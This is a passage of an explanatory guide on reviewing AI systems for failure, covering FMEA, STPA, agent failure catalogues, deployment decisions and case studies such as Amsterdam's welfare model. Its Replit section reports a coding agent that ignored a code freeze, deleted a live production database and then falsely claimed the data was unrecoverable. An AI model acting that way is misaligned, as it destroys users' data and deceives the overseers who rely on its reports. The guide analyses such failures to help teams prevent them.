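The models were much worse at rating failures than at suggesting them. Their average RPN was 110, while the experts' was 36. Part of the gap arose because the team kept the higher score when two models suggested the same failure. More tellingly, for a random pair of failures, the models and the experts agreed on which had the higher RPN about 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. This is close to no agreement, though Nair and colleagues call it modest. The review *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025)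 also lists inconsistent ratings as a main limitation of language models. Some of the models in the radiotherapy study are now old, and newer ones may do better, but an organisation should test that on its own past incidents before relying on their ratings.

Polished writing can also make faults harder to notice. In *Trust at Your Own Peril*, Topcu (2025) compared engineering documents written by language models with an expert's version. When the models were prompted carefully, text-analysis software could not tell their documents from the expert's, yet the models' documents contained serious flaws that could be hard to detect. A team that starts from a model's neat table of 50 failures may spend its meeting correcting the wording instead of looking for what is missing. People should write their own lists first, then ask the model for additions, and rate every failure themselves.

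## Finding failures that no single component causes

An FMEA examines a process one step at a time, so it can miss harm that arises when every step works as intended. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives an example from the Washington state ferries. A car-rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. Parked cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the devices disabled the rental cars, which then blocked the ferries until tow trucks came. The devices worked as designed, so asking how they could fail would not have revealed the problem.

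Leveson and Thomas point out that studying parts separately assumes that each part behaves the same alone as it does in the whole, and that there are no feedback loops. This is safe for some purposes, such as calculating a machine's weight from the weights of its parts, but a fraud system breaks both assumptions. Analysts decide differently once they see a score, and their decisions become training data for the next version of the model.

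### The four steps of STPA

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson of MIT developed, is a method for finding commands that would be unsafe in some situation, even if nothing has broken. It treats a system as a set of controllers, which can be people, programs or organisations. Each controller gives commands, called control actions, and gets feedback about their results. It also relies on a model of the current situation, which may be wrong.

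1. **Define the losses and hazards.** A loss is anything the people involved are unwilling to lose, such as money, data or a customer's access to her account. A hazard is a state of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst circumstances. Each hazard, turned round, gives a constraint that the system must satisfy.
2. **Draw the control structure.** The diagram shows who can command whom and what feedback comes back. An arrow means only that a controller can send a command. The recipient may still ignore it.
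3. **Find the unsafe control actions.** For each command, the team asks when it would create a hazard.
4. **Write the loss scenarios.** These explain why a controller might give an unsafe command, or why nothing carries out a safe one.

A control action can be unsafe in four ways. The examples here concern a bank's power to block an account.

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The bank does not block an account that a thief controls |
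| Given when harmful | The bank blocks an honest customer's account on the day her rent is due |
| Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The bank blocks the thief's account after the money has left |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The bank keeps the block for three weeks after the customer has proved her innocence |

Leveson and Thomas maintain that these four kinds cover every unsafe command. A command of the wrong size, such as a block on all of a customer's accounts instead of one, belongs to the kind where giving the command is harmful. Every entry must also state the situation that makes the command unsafe, because a bank that wrote only "blocking an account is unsafe" would have to stop blocking accounts altogether.

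The team keeps an unsafe control action on the list even if a safeguard already exists, because the safeguard may fail when it is needed.

### What happened at Replit

Replit's platform lets people create software by describing it to a coding agent. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent nine days building an app there. He ordered a code freeze, a period in which nothing may change, but the agent then deleted the app's live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, according to SaaStr.

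Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed in a post quoted by Fortune (2025) that an agent in development had deleted data from the production database. He wrote, "Unacceptable and should never be possible".

According to SaaStr, the agent could reach live data because Replit used a single database for both the unfinished version of an app and the version that customers used. Lemkin's team had not realised this. After the deletion, the agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that he could not recover the data, but Replit's rollback function restored it.

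Other details are less certain. The widely repeated explanation that the agent "panicked" when its database queries returned nothing comes from the agent's own messages, which are weak evidence of the cause. SaaStr writes that Lemkin gave eleven warnings in capital letters about the freeze, but The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) connects them with a different fault, in which the agent filled a database with 4,000 fictional people. NDTV reports that Masad promised a postmortem to establish what had happened.

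The analysis below needs only three of these facts: the shared database, the freeze that had no effect and the false message about recovery.

### STPA applied to the Replit incident

**Losses and hazards.** The main loss is irreplaceable customer data. One hazard is that live records disappear or change without the owner's approval, and another is that the owner cannot restore them. The first hazard implies the constraint that development work must not delete or change live data, which cannot be guaranteed when development and production share a database.

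Replit is at the top of the control structure because it decides which databases the agent can reach and which controls users have. Lemkin is next and instructs the agent in a chat window. The agent sends commands to the code and the database, and gets back query results and error messages. Lemkin learns about the database largely from what the agent writes to him.

In this description, Lemkin's freeze goes only to the agent, so the database accepts the same commands during a freeze as before it. The missing constraint is that the platform itself must enforce a freeze, for instance by withdrawing the agent's permission to write.

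The incident involved three unsafe control actions. The agent deleted records from the live database during a freeze, a command that would have been routine on a test copy but was harmful here. Replit's platform did not give a command that was needed, which was to refuse the deletion. The freeze also stopped having any effect before Lemkin lifted it, and he reported that this happened again on 20 July. The constraint is that the agent's sessions must be unable to delete live records, whatever instructions the agent gets.

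Another entry was a near miss. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might never have used the rollback, even though a good copy existed.

**Loss scenarios.** The freeze was a safe command that nothing carried out. The near miss happened because the person in charge got his feedback from the agent, which gave him a false picture of the situation. SaaStr adds that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. The Stack quotes a description of the rollback function that covers "any database changes", so the correct answer existed in writing. The missing constraint is that an owner must be able to see and restore backups without asking the agent.

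| Step | Missing constraint | What Replit did |
|---|---|---|
| Losses and hazards | Development work must leave live data alone | Introduced separate development and production databases |
| Control structure | A freeze must take effect in the platform | Promised a planning-only mode |
| Unsafe control actions | The agent's sessions must have no power to delete live records | Connected the agent's sessions to the development database |
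| Loss scenarios | Owners must be able to check and restore backups themselves | Added one-click restore and gave the agent the documentation |

Replit's current documentation describes the separate databases, and Palmer (2025), the company's head of developer relations, announced on 1 August that the agent could access the documentation. Two of the changes seem weaker than the others. A planning-only mode lets a user discuss ideas safely, but SaaStr doubts that it enforces a freeze once the user leaves that mode. Access to the documentation should make the agent's answers more accurate, but a user who relies on those answers still has no independent check on them.

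The agent broke an explicit instruction, so this case does involve a component fault. A competent FMEA could well have included the row "the agent can delete live records" and led to the most important fix. STPA shows why one component's failure to follow an instruction could do so much damage, and it finds the unenforced freeze and the false message about recovery, which a list of technical faults might leave out. However, the right diagram is much easier to draw after an accident than before one.

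### Three fraud checks that rely on each other

Suppose a bank's model team tolerates many false positives because analysts check every flag. The analysts work fast because customers can appeal. Because each block has both a model flag and an analyst's approval behind it, the appeals desk rarely lifts one. The model team still meets its target for recall, the analysts meet theirs for speed, and the appeals desk meets its target for reply time.

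The table shows invented figures for 1,000 honest customers whom the model has flagged. In both columns, half of the blocked customers appeal.

| | Each check is independent | Each relies on the others |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts block | 200 | 500 |
| Customers appeal | 100 | 250 |
| Appeals desk lifts the block | 80 | 50 |
| Still blocked | 120 | 450 |

A manager who looked only at appeals would see their success rate fall from 80% to 20% and might conclude that the bank had become more accurate. If the bank then counts every block still in force as confirmed fraud, it will label 450 honest customers as fraudsters in the training data, and the next model will flag more people like them.

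In STPA's terms, the appeals desk fails to lift an honest customer's block because it wrongly believes the analyst's decision is independent evidence, when the analyst had seen the score. The desk should judge the customer's evidence before it sees the score or the analyst's decision. All three teams also need the results of random audits.

### Catalogues of agent failures

A failure catalogue lists problems that other people have already found or predicted. It takes little effort to use as a second source, because a team can go through it in a meeting and ask whether each problem could arise in its own system.

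Microsoft's *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi and colleagues, April 2025) classifies 27 failure modes of AI agents as either security or safety failures, and as either novel or existing. Security failures compromise the system's confidentiality, availability or integrity, while safety failures typically harm users or society. Novel failures occur only in agents, while existing ones also occur in other AI systems but matter more in agents. The taxonomy draws on work by Microsoft's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, and on interviews with outside developers.

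| | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | 4, such as an organisation losing knowledge it has handed to agents | 6, such as one agent impersonating another |
| Existing | 7, such as misinterpreted instructions | 10, such as incorrect permissions |

In June 2026 Microsoft added seven categories after a year of testing deployed systems:

- compromised tools or components from suppliers
- redirection of an agent's goal
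- false claims of identity or authority between agents
- misleading content on the screens that agents read
- gradual contamination of a long session
- abuse of the standard protocols that connect agents to tools
- disclosure of the system's internal design

The tests confirmed some of the original predictions, refuted others and revealed failures the team had not anticipated. They also exposed sequences of actions in which no single step clearly needed human review but the combined result did. Most of the systems could not examine a whole session for such patterns, so an approver who judged each request separately would have had little chance of noticing them.

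In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Mert Cemri and colleagues derived 14 failure modes from 150 traces, which are full records of several language-model agents working together on a task. The failure modes fall into three groups: poor system design, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking of the result. The team later released a dataset of more than 1,600 labelled traces.

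The human raters agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. This measure removes the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If raters would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.88 means they agreed 94% of the time. People can therefore apply the categories consistently. The figure does not measure how complete the list is, since two raters can agree perfectly even when the list is missing an important category.

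In December 2025, OWASP, a software security non-profit, published a top ten of security risks for agentic applications, including misused tools, excessive privileges and poisoned memory. Two of its categories are close to this section's subject: cascading failure, in which a fault spreads from one agent to others, and the exploitation of people's trust in agents.

A catalogue cannot contain the facts of a particular organisation. Microsoft's list included incorrect permissions, insufficient isolation, hallucinations and misinterpreted instructions three months before the Replit incident, but Lemkin could not have learned from any general list that his test app and his live app shared a database. A catalogue also cannot include failures that nobody has yet seen or imagined, and Bryan and colleagues state that theirs is not exhaustive. Theirs also leaves out failures inherited from the underlying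 language model, unless those failures differ in some way when they occur in an agent.

Microsoft recommends using its catalogue to ask whether each failure could occur, under what conditions, and which control would detect or prevent it, rather than treating the catalogue as a compliance checklist. A team should make its own lists before consulting the catalogue or a language model's suggestions.

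### Whether STPA finds more than FMEA

Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison they know of, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, and took less time and money. But they are describing their own method, and the only evidence they cite is a set of presentations from MIT workshops on STPA.

Other work is less favourable to STPA. In 2019 Sardar Muhammad Sulaman and colleagues compared FMEA and STPA on the same collision-avoidance system for cars and got similar results from both. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) recommends STPA for software with machine-learning components, but describes it as labour-intensive and dependent on experts, which is hard to reconcile with the claim of lower cost.

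Shalaleh Rismani and colleagues applied both methods to text-to-image models in 2023, examining how data was prepared, how several models were combined, and how the product was used. Both methods uncovered social and ethical risks, although neither was designed to. Many of the problems arose between models, between the product and its users, or between development teams, so testing the model alone would have missed them.

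More recent work adapts STPA to machine learning. The method traditionally covers death, damage and pollution, and *From Silos to Systems* (2024) provides guidelines for extending it to other harms from algorithms. A benefits agency needs this because its worst losses are wrongful accusations and missed rent. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) adds the process that produces the model, from data collection onwards, to the control structure. Mislabelled fraud cases then appear in the diagram as faulty feedback to the developer.

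The last step of STPA is the hardest to apply to a trained model. An engineer can read the rules of an aircraft's brake controller and work out when it would give the wrong command. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts the method to systems that learn by trial and error, notes that the steps correspond clearly to engineered components but must be reinterpreted for a trained neural network. A team can identify when it would be unsafe for a coding agent to delete something, but often cannot explain why the agent would try, so the team may do better to make those deletions impossible.

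These studies are not enough to establish which method finds more failures, because each covers only one or a few systems and the results depend heavily on who does the analysis. The two English hospital teams used the same method on the same process, but only 17 of the 83 failures they identified were found by both. A difference of that size between an FMEA and an STPA might therefore not be caused by the methods at all.

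STPA considers the worst case without estimating how likely each scenario is, so a team still has to decide what to fix first. FMEA ranks failures by priority, though imprecisely. A small organisation could use FMEA for ordinary steps and limit STPA to commands it cannot reverse, such as stopping a benefit, sending money or deleting data.

### Estimating how many failures nobody has found

Two independent lists can provide a rough estimate of how many items both missed. Biologists use the same calculation, called capture–recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark the fish from one catch, release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked.

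Suppose one team finds 20 failure modes and another finds 25, with 10 on both lists. The second team found 10 of the first team's 20, or half. If it was equally good at finding all the others, its 25 are also half of the total, so the total is 50. In general,

estimated total = (first list × second list) / number on both lists = (20 × 25) / 10 = 50

Together the teams found 20 + 25 − 10 = 35 different failure modes, which leaves an estimated 15 that neither found. The estimate is imprecise because the numbers are so small. A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval for the total that reaches up to about 63, and the total cannot be below the 35 already found.

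For the English hospital teams, the same formula gives (50 × 50) / 17 ≈ 147 possible failures, about 64 more than they found.

The calculation assumes that every failure mode is equally easy to find, which is almost never true. Anyone analysing a fraud system will think of outdated data, but few will think of an appeals desk that places too much trust in analysts. The next table shows how 100 failure modes could produce the same two lists.

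| | Actual number | First team finds | Second team finds | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 20 | 12 | 15 | 9 |
| Obscure | 80 | 8 | 10 | 1 |
| Total | 100 | 20 | 25 | 10 |

The teams work independently, and the formula is correct within each row: (12 × 15) / 9 = 20 and (8 × 10) / 1 = 80. But applied to the totals, it gives 50, half the true number of 100. Both teams tend to find the obvious failures, so their lists overlap heavily, which makes the search look more complete than it is. Estimating each row separately would fix this in theory, but nobody knows in advance which undiscovered failures are obscure, and an estimate based on a single shared failure is very unreliable.

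Teams that talk to each other or start from the same catalogue also overlap too much, which makes the estimate too low. A team of data engineers and a team of appeals staff may find different things because of their jobs, and the small overlap will make the estimate too high. The estimate will also be too high if both teams find the same failure but describe it so differently that nobody matches the two entries. Someone therefore has to compare the lists by meaning before counting.

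When two similar teams have worked separately, a reviewer should treat the estimate of 15 missing failures as closer to a minimum than a best guess. If the estimated number missing is large compared with the number found, another search is worthwhile, preferably by people with different experience. The organisation also needs safeguards that work without anyone knowing the cause of a failure in advance. For example, a tested backup that the agent cannot reach protects customer data from a mistaken command, a stolen password or a failure nobody listed.

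## Turning the findings into a decision to deploy

By this stage a reviewer knows what explanations people get, how well they oversee the system, and how it could fail. Each finding affects the others. A failure mode is tolerable only if something prevents it or detects it in time. A person often has to detect the failure, and how often they catch it depends on what they can see and understand.

### When the safeguard is a person

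One row in the coding agent's FMEA was a trial refund that runs on the live database. A team that relies on the rule "an approver checks every command" might rate it 9 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 2 for detection, meaning the failure is easy to catch. The car industry's table gives that combination a low priority, so the team would not be required to act.

Suppose the company then plants 70 harmless imitations of this command in ordinary sessions. The approvers stop ten, or one in seven, which is close to the rate among the testers in Anthropic's experiment. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 24%, so the catch rate is poor even at the upper end. If the agent makes this mistake ten times a year, eight or nine would get through at a one-in-seven catch rate, compared with one every two years at a 95% catch rate.

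The table uses invented figures to show how the row changes as the company responds. Before running the test, the team should decide which rating to give each catch rate.

| State of the system | Caught in test | Severity, occurrence, detection | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approver checks each command (assumed) | Not tested | 9, 3, 2 | Low |
| The same, after the test | 10 of 70 | 9, 3, 9 | High |
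| Request shows the target database and the total sum | 50 of 70 | 9, 3, 5 | Medium |
| Agent also loses its credentials for the live database | 50 of 70 | 9, 1, 5 | Low |

Showing the target and the sum makes the request easier to understand, which raises the catch rate and lowers the detection rating. Removing the credentials helps more, because preventing the failure in that row no longer depends on anyone paying attention.

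The same reasoning applies to the bank whose new system recorded old accounts as newly opened. An analyst can catch the error by comparing the opening dates in the old and new systems, but not if the analyst sees only that account age raised the score. In such a test, Michigan's examiners would probably have caught almost none of the wage-averaging errors.

A reviewer should also find every row that lists the same person as its safeguard. Six rows may each send one approver a reasonable number of requests a day, but she has to handle all of them. If her catch rate was measured at 40 requests a day and the finished system will send her 200, the measured rate is too high.

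### Approve, limit, redesign or refuse

| Outcome | When it fits | What the record needs in particular |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Tests show that the safeguards work, and the risk owner accepts what remains | The test results and the conditions they apply to |
| Approve with limits | The results are good, but some questions need live use | The limits, what the trial must show, and who can end it |
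| Redesign | A serious failure has a practical remedy | The failure, the remedy and the test to repeat |
| Refuse | No practical safeguard is good enough, or the purpose is wrong | The deciding reason, and what evidence would change it |

Ways of limiting a system differ in what reviewers can learn from them and what risks remain. In shadow running, a fraud model scores live payments, but its scores have no effect. The bank can measure recall and false positives this way, but it can't find out how analysts react to the scores. It can learn that from a small pilot, though the model's mistakes could then affect some real customers. A coding agent with read-only access can inspect a live system without changing it, but it could still leak what it reads.

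Even if a trial of *n* independent cases has no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For example, an agent that prepares 300 refunds without a mistake may still get one in a hundred wrong. The organisation should lift the limits once it has enough evidence, rather than on a fixed date.

Calling a deployment a pilot should not exempt it from review. Vought exempts a federal pilot from the minimum practices only if it is limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer has certified it. The agency must also let people opt in and out when possible, and still apply the practices where practicable.

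### What to record and when to review again

Whatever the outcome, the record should contain the evidence, the residual risk, the name of the person who accepts it and the events that would reopen the review. The evidence should include individual test results as well as averages, so that someone else can recalculate the averages. "Residual risk: low" is too vague for anyone to accept responsibly. A useful entry for the refund agent would be "We expect at most one wrong batch a year, worth up to €5,000. The head of payments accepts this risk until [date]."

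When an organisation decides not to deploy a system, nobody accepts the system's residual risk, but someone is still responsible for the process that continues in its place. That process may also make mistakes, so the record should include its error rate, if known.

For reopening a review, M-25-21 has a helpful concept, the "significant modification". This is a change to the system, or to how or where people use it, that alters its impact enough to make earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading. In practice, the reviewer can ask of any change whether the old test results still describe the system. Some changes should reopen the review automatically:

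- **A new model version.** An agent based on a new model may make different mistakes, and its requests may be harder to judge.
- **Wider permissions.** Access to live data can turn a harmless failure into a severe one.
- **New fraud patterns.** One sign is that random audits find more fraud among approved payments than the record predicted.
- **Fewer or busier reviewers.** The measured catch rate no longer applies if each person has twice as many cases.

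Staff cuts are easy to overlook as a reason to reopen a review because the software has not changed. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) described human oversight as untenable because of cuts. An agency that has lost oversight staff should reopen every review that relied on them.

Someone also has to notice that a trigger has occurred. Software can report a new model version or a changed permission immediately if the vendor discloses its updates, but a change in fraud patterns takes longer to detect.

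### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Starting in 2021, Amsterdam tried to build a fair and effective model for selecting welfare applications to investigate. The city took most of the precautions experts recommend, but abandoned the model after a live pilot.

Staff had been choosing which applications to investigate. The city wanted to prevent wrongful payments, which can leave people in debt, and to spare honest applicants an unpleasant investigation. Its model, Smart Check, was an explainable boosting machine, one of the readable designs described earlier. According to the city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register, the model learned from historical data and used 15 data points about the applicant's address, housing, income, assets and earlier benefits. It labelled each application as worth investigating or not.

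No label could decide a claim by itself. The city's procedure had three human steps:

1. An enforcement officer checked whether a flagged application really merited investigation.
2. If it did, a second officer investigated and gave an opinion.
3. An employee in the income department made the decision.

Staff could also refer an application that the model had not flagged. The city wrote instructions to counter automation bias and trained the people who would use the labels. It completed data protection and human rights assessments, among others. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) reports that the Participatieraad, a citizen council on work and income, advised on the model's design and use.

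After early tests found bias, the city revised the model. In the city's analysis before the pilot, the revised model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics, including age, nationality and country of birth. The city also expected it to select cases better than staff, with fewer needless investigations.

The pilot ran on real applications from April to July 2023 and did not meet those expectations. In 2025, MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw published an investigation based on several versions of the model and data on how it had assessed real applicants. The city had released this material after a public records request. City officials had concluded from the pilot that the system was neither fair nor effective. Some biases remained, including one against women, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's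 summary of the project, and the city scrapped the model. The register lists its end date as September 2023.

One reading is that the review worked. Tests on past data had favoured the model, and an organisation that stopped there would have deployed it. The pilot exposed the problem while the model was still on trial, and officials were willing to abandon a project on which they had spent a great deal of time and money. Few systems in this field have ended so well; Michigan's agency, for example, kept MiDAS running for 22 months.

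The other reading is that the approach was flawed from the start, and that careful procedure only delayed the discovery. The city's description of the training gives this some support. The model was trained to find patterns associated with applications that officials had decided needed further investigation. If officials had looked harder at some groups, they would have found more problems there, and the model could have learned the officials' habits along with any real signs of fraud. Correcting the model on those same records doesn't fix this, because the records don't show what officials would have found among the people they never investigated. Some critics would object to scoring welfare applicants for suspicion at all, and no bias test could answer that objection.

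The two readings are compatible. The pilot successfully tested whether to deploy this model, but it came late for deciding whether to build one. One failed model also does not prove that every such model must fail. The city could have addressed part of the second objection more cheaply at the start by investigating a random sample of applications and checking how well its historical labels matched the results.

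Stopping the model did not make the existing process fair. The city's analysis had suggested that the staff's selections treated groups less equally than the model did, at least on past data. A random sample would also have helped to test this.

Other cities planning a pilot should first work out how large it needs to be. Suppose a model wrongly flags 20% of honest men and 25% of honest women. A pilot would need about 1,100 honest applicants of each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. Differences involving smaller groups, such as people of one nationality, would take longer to find.

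The register entry also shows how a record can go out of date. Its latest version, from September 2025, marks Smart Check as out of use but still lists the advantages expected before the pilot. It doesn't give the pilot's results or the reason for stopping. A city that consulted the entry before building a similar model would learn little from Amsterdam's experience.

### US agencies after the April 2026 deadline

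American agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document the minimum practices for their high-impact AI uses or stop those uses. In 2025, 41 agencies listed more than 3,600 AI uses in their published inventories, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*. GovExec (2026) reported that agencies classed 445 as high-impact, including 215 at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* counts another 110 uses that agencies judged not to be high-impact, although they fall into categories that OMB presumes are.

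FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that 28 agencies had responded in widely different ways when the deadline passed.

| Agency | Position after the deadline |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses; moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them |
| Labor | Reported full compliance; listed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information |
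| NASA | Stated that its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but the inventory showed no completed independent review |
| State | Retired one use; gave no information on appeals for the other two |
| Energy | Reclassified two deployed uses, both Microsoft Copilot products, as not high-impact |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records system; its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |

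Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had neither published an updated inventory nor answered FedScoop's questions. Homeland Security's high-impact uses include Mobile Fortify, an app that identifies people from photographs agents take of them.

FedScoop found only one waiver in use. The Department of Energy had waived the independent review of a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, although it did not class the tool as high-impact.

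Reclassifying a system seems to be an easier way to avoid the required practices than waiving them. A chief AI officer who waives a practice must justify it with a risk assessment of that system, report it to OMB within 30 days and certify every year that it is still valid. Deciding that a presumed high-impact use does not meet the definition takes only a written notice and a published summary, with no yearly certification. Many of these decisions may be correct, since a general office assistant is seldom a principal basis for anything important. But a wrong one exempts the system from all seven practices, rather than only those named in a waiver.

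The Small Business Administration (SBA) had reported no high-impact uses of AI, but in September 2026 its inspector general drew attention to a pilot, missing from the agency's inventory, that was meant to detect fraud in pandemic loans. Managers said the pilot was not high-impact, even though it could flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) links the pilot to a $300,000 contract with the software company Palantir. SBA (2026) had already announced in July that it was formalising the pilot and deploying the software in its fraud investigations, so any exemption for a small, short trial would have been hard to defend.

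The USDA inspector general's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026) found similar gaps. It examined eight AI uses that looked high-impact from their descriptions and found that the department's technology office had not carried out or documented the required reviews for them. Of the department's 82 operational uses, 73 had no authorisation to operate, a separate security approval that every USDA system needs. The inspectors also could not confirm that the inventory of AI uses was complete, because it relied on system owners' reports.

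Auditors at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) reviewed records of data checks for five high-impact AI uses and found that four had no testing documents. Managers said staff had done the checks but had not prioritized documenting them. According to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026), the agency promised to complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact uses by November 2026, seven months after the deadline.

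Outsiders can check only part of this. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that 65 of the IRS's 126 active AI uses were too sensitive to list in the public inventory or exempt from it as research.

### When a review becomes paperwork

A common objection is that reviews turn into form-filling. Staff learn which answers get a system approved, and the same system goes live as would have without a review. The American record lends this objection some support. The VA's completed fields show that someone answered the questions for all 90 uses, but not whether the answers were true or the safeguards worked.

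Less paperwork is not obviously better, though. Without documents, auditors could not verify what the IRS managers told them. At the VA, leaders who wanted to reduce barriers to innovation gave clinical staff AI chat tools without adequate safeguards, according to FedScoop's *VA clinical staff rushed to use generative AI without oversight, watchdog finds*. The VA's inspector general told the department to evaluate those tools as high-impact. Reviewers can probably cut most of the questions on a long form, but they have to keep the test results.

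Several kinds of evidence help distinguish a real review from a formality. Dates are the easiest to check, since an assessment signed after deployment cannot have influenced the decision to deploy. A real review should also have changed something, so the record might show a failed test followed by a redesign, or a permission that the developer requested and was denied. Amsterdam's decision to stop is unusually clear evidence that a review changed something. The VA's withdrawal of four uses is weaker evidence, because the department may have had other reasons.

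A record of approving everything is harder to interpret. Suppose a review board has approved 40 systems in a row. If one system in five had a serious fault and the board could spot 80% of such faults, the chance of it approving all 40 would be about 0.1% (0.84⁴⁰), so the board is almost certainly missing faults. But if only one in fifty had a serious fault, the chance would be about 52%, and the run would be very weak evidence that the board misses faults. Developers may also have fixed their systems beforehand because they knew the board was strict.

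Comparing the review's predictions with later events gives better evidence of whether the review process works. If reviewers predicted that analysts would wrongly block 12% of the honest customers they reviewed, and an audit six months later finds 20%, the reviewers will reopen the case if the process works, but nobody will look up the prediction if it is only a formality.

The most direct check is to test reviewers in the same way as analysts and approvers. The organisation can occasionally send them a proposal with planted faults, such as test data that was also used to train the model, or a detection rating of 2 that no test supports. Reviewers should know that this happens, but not when. If they approve the faulty proposal, their approvals of real proposals deserve less trust.
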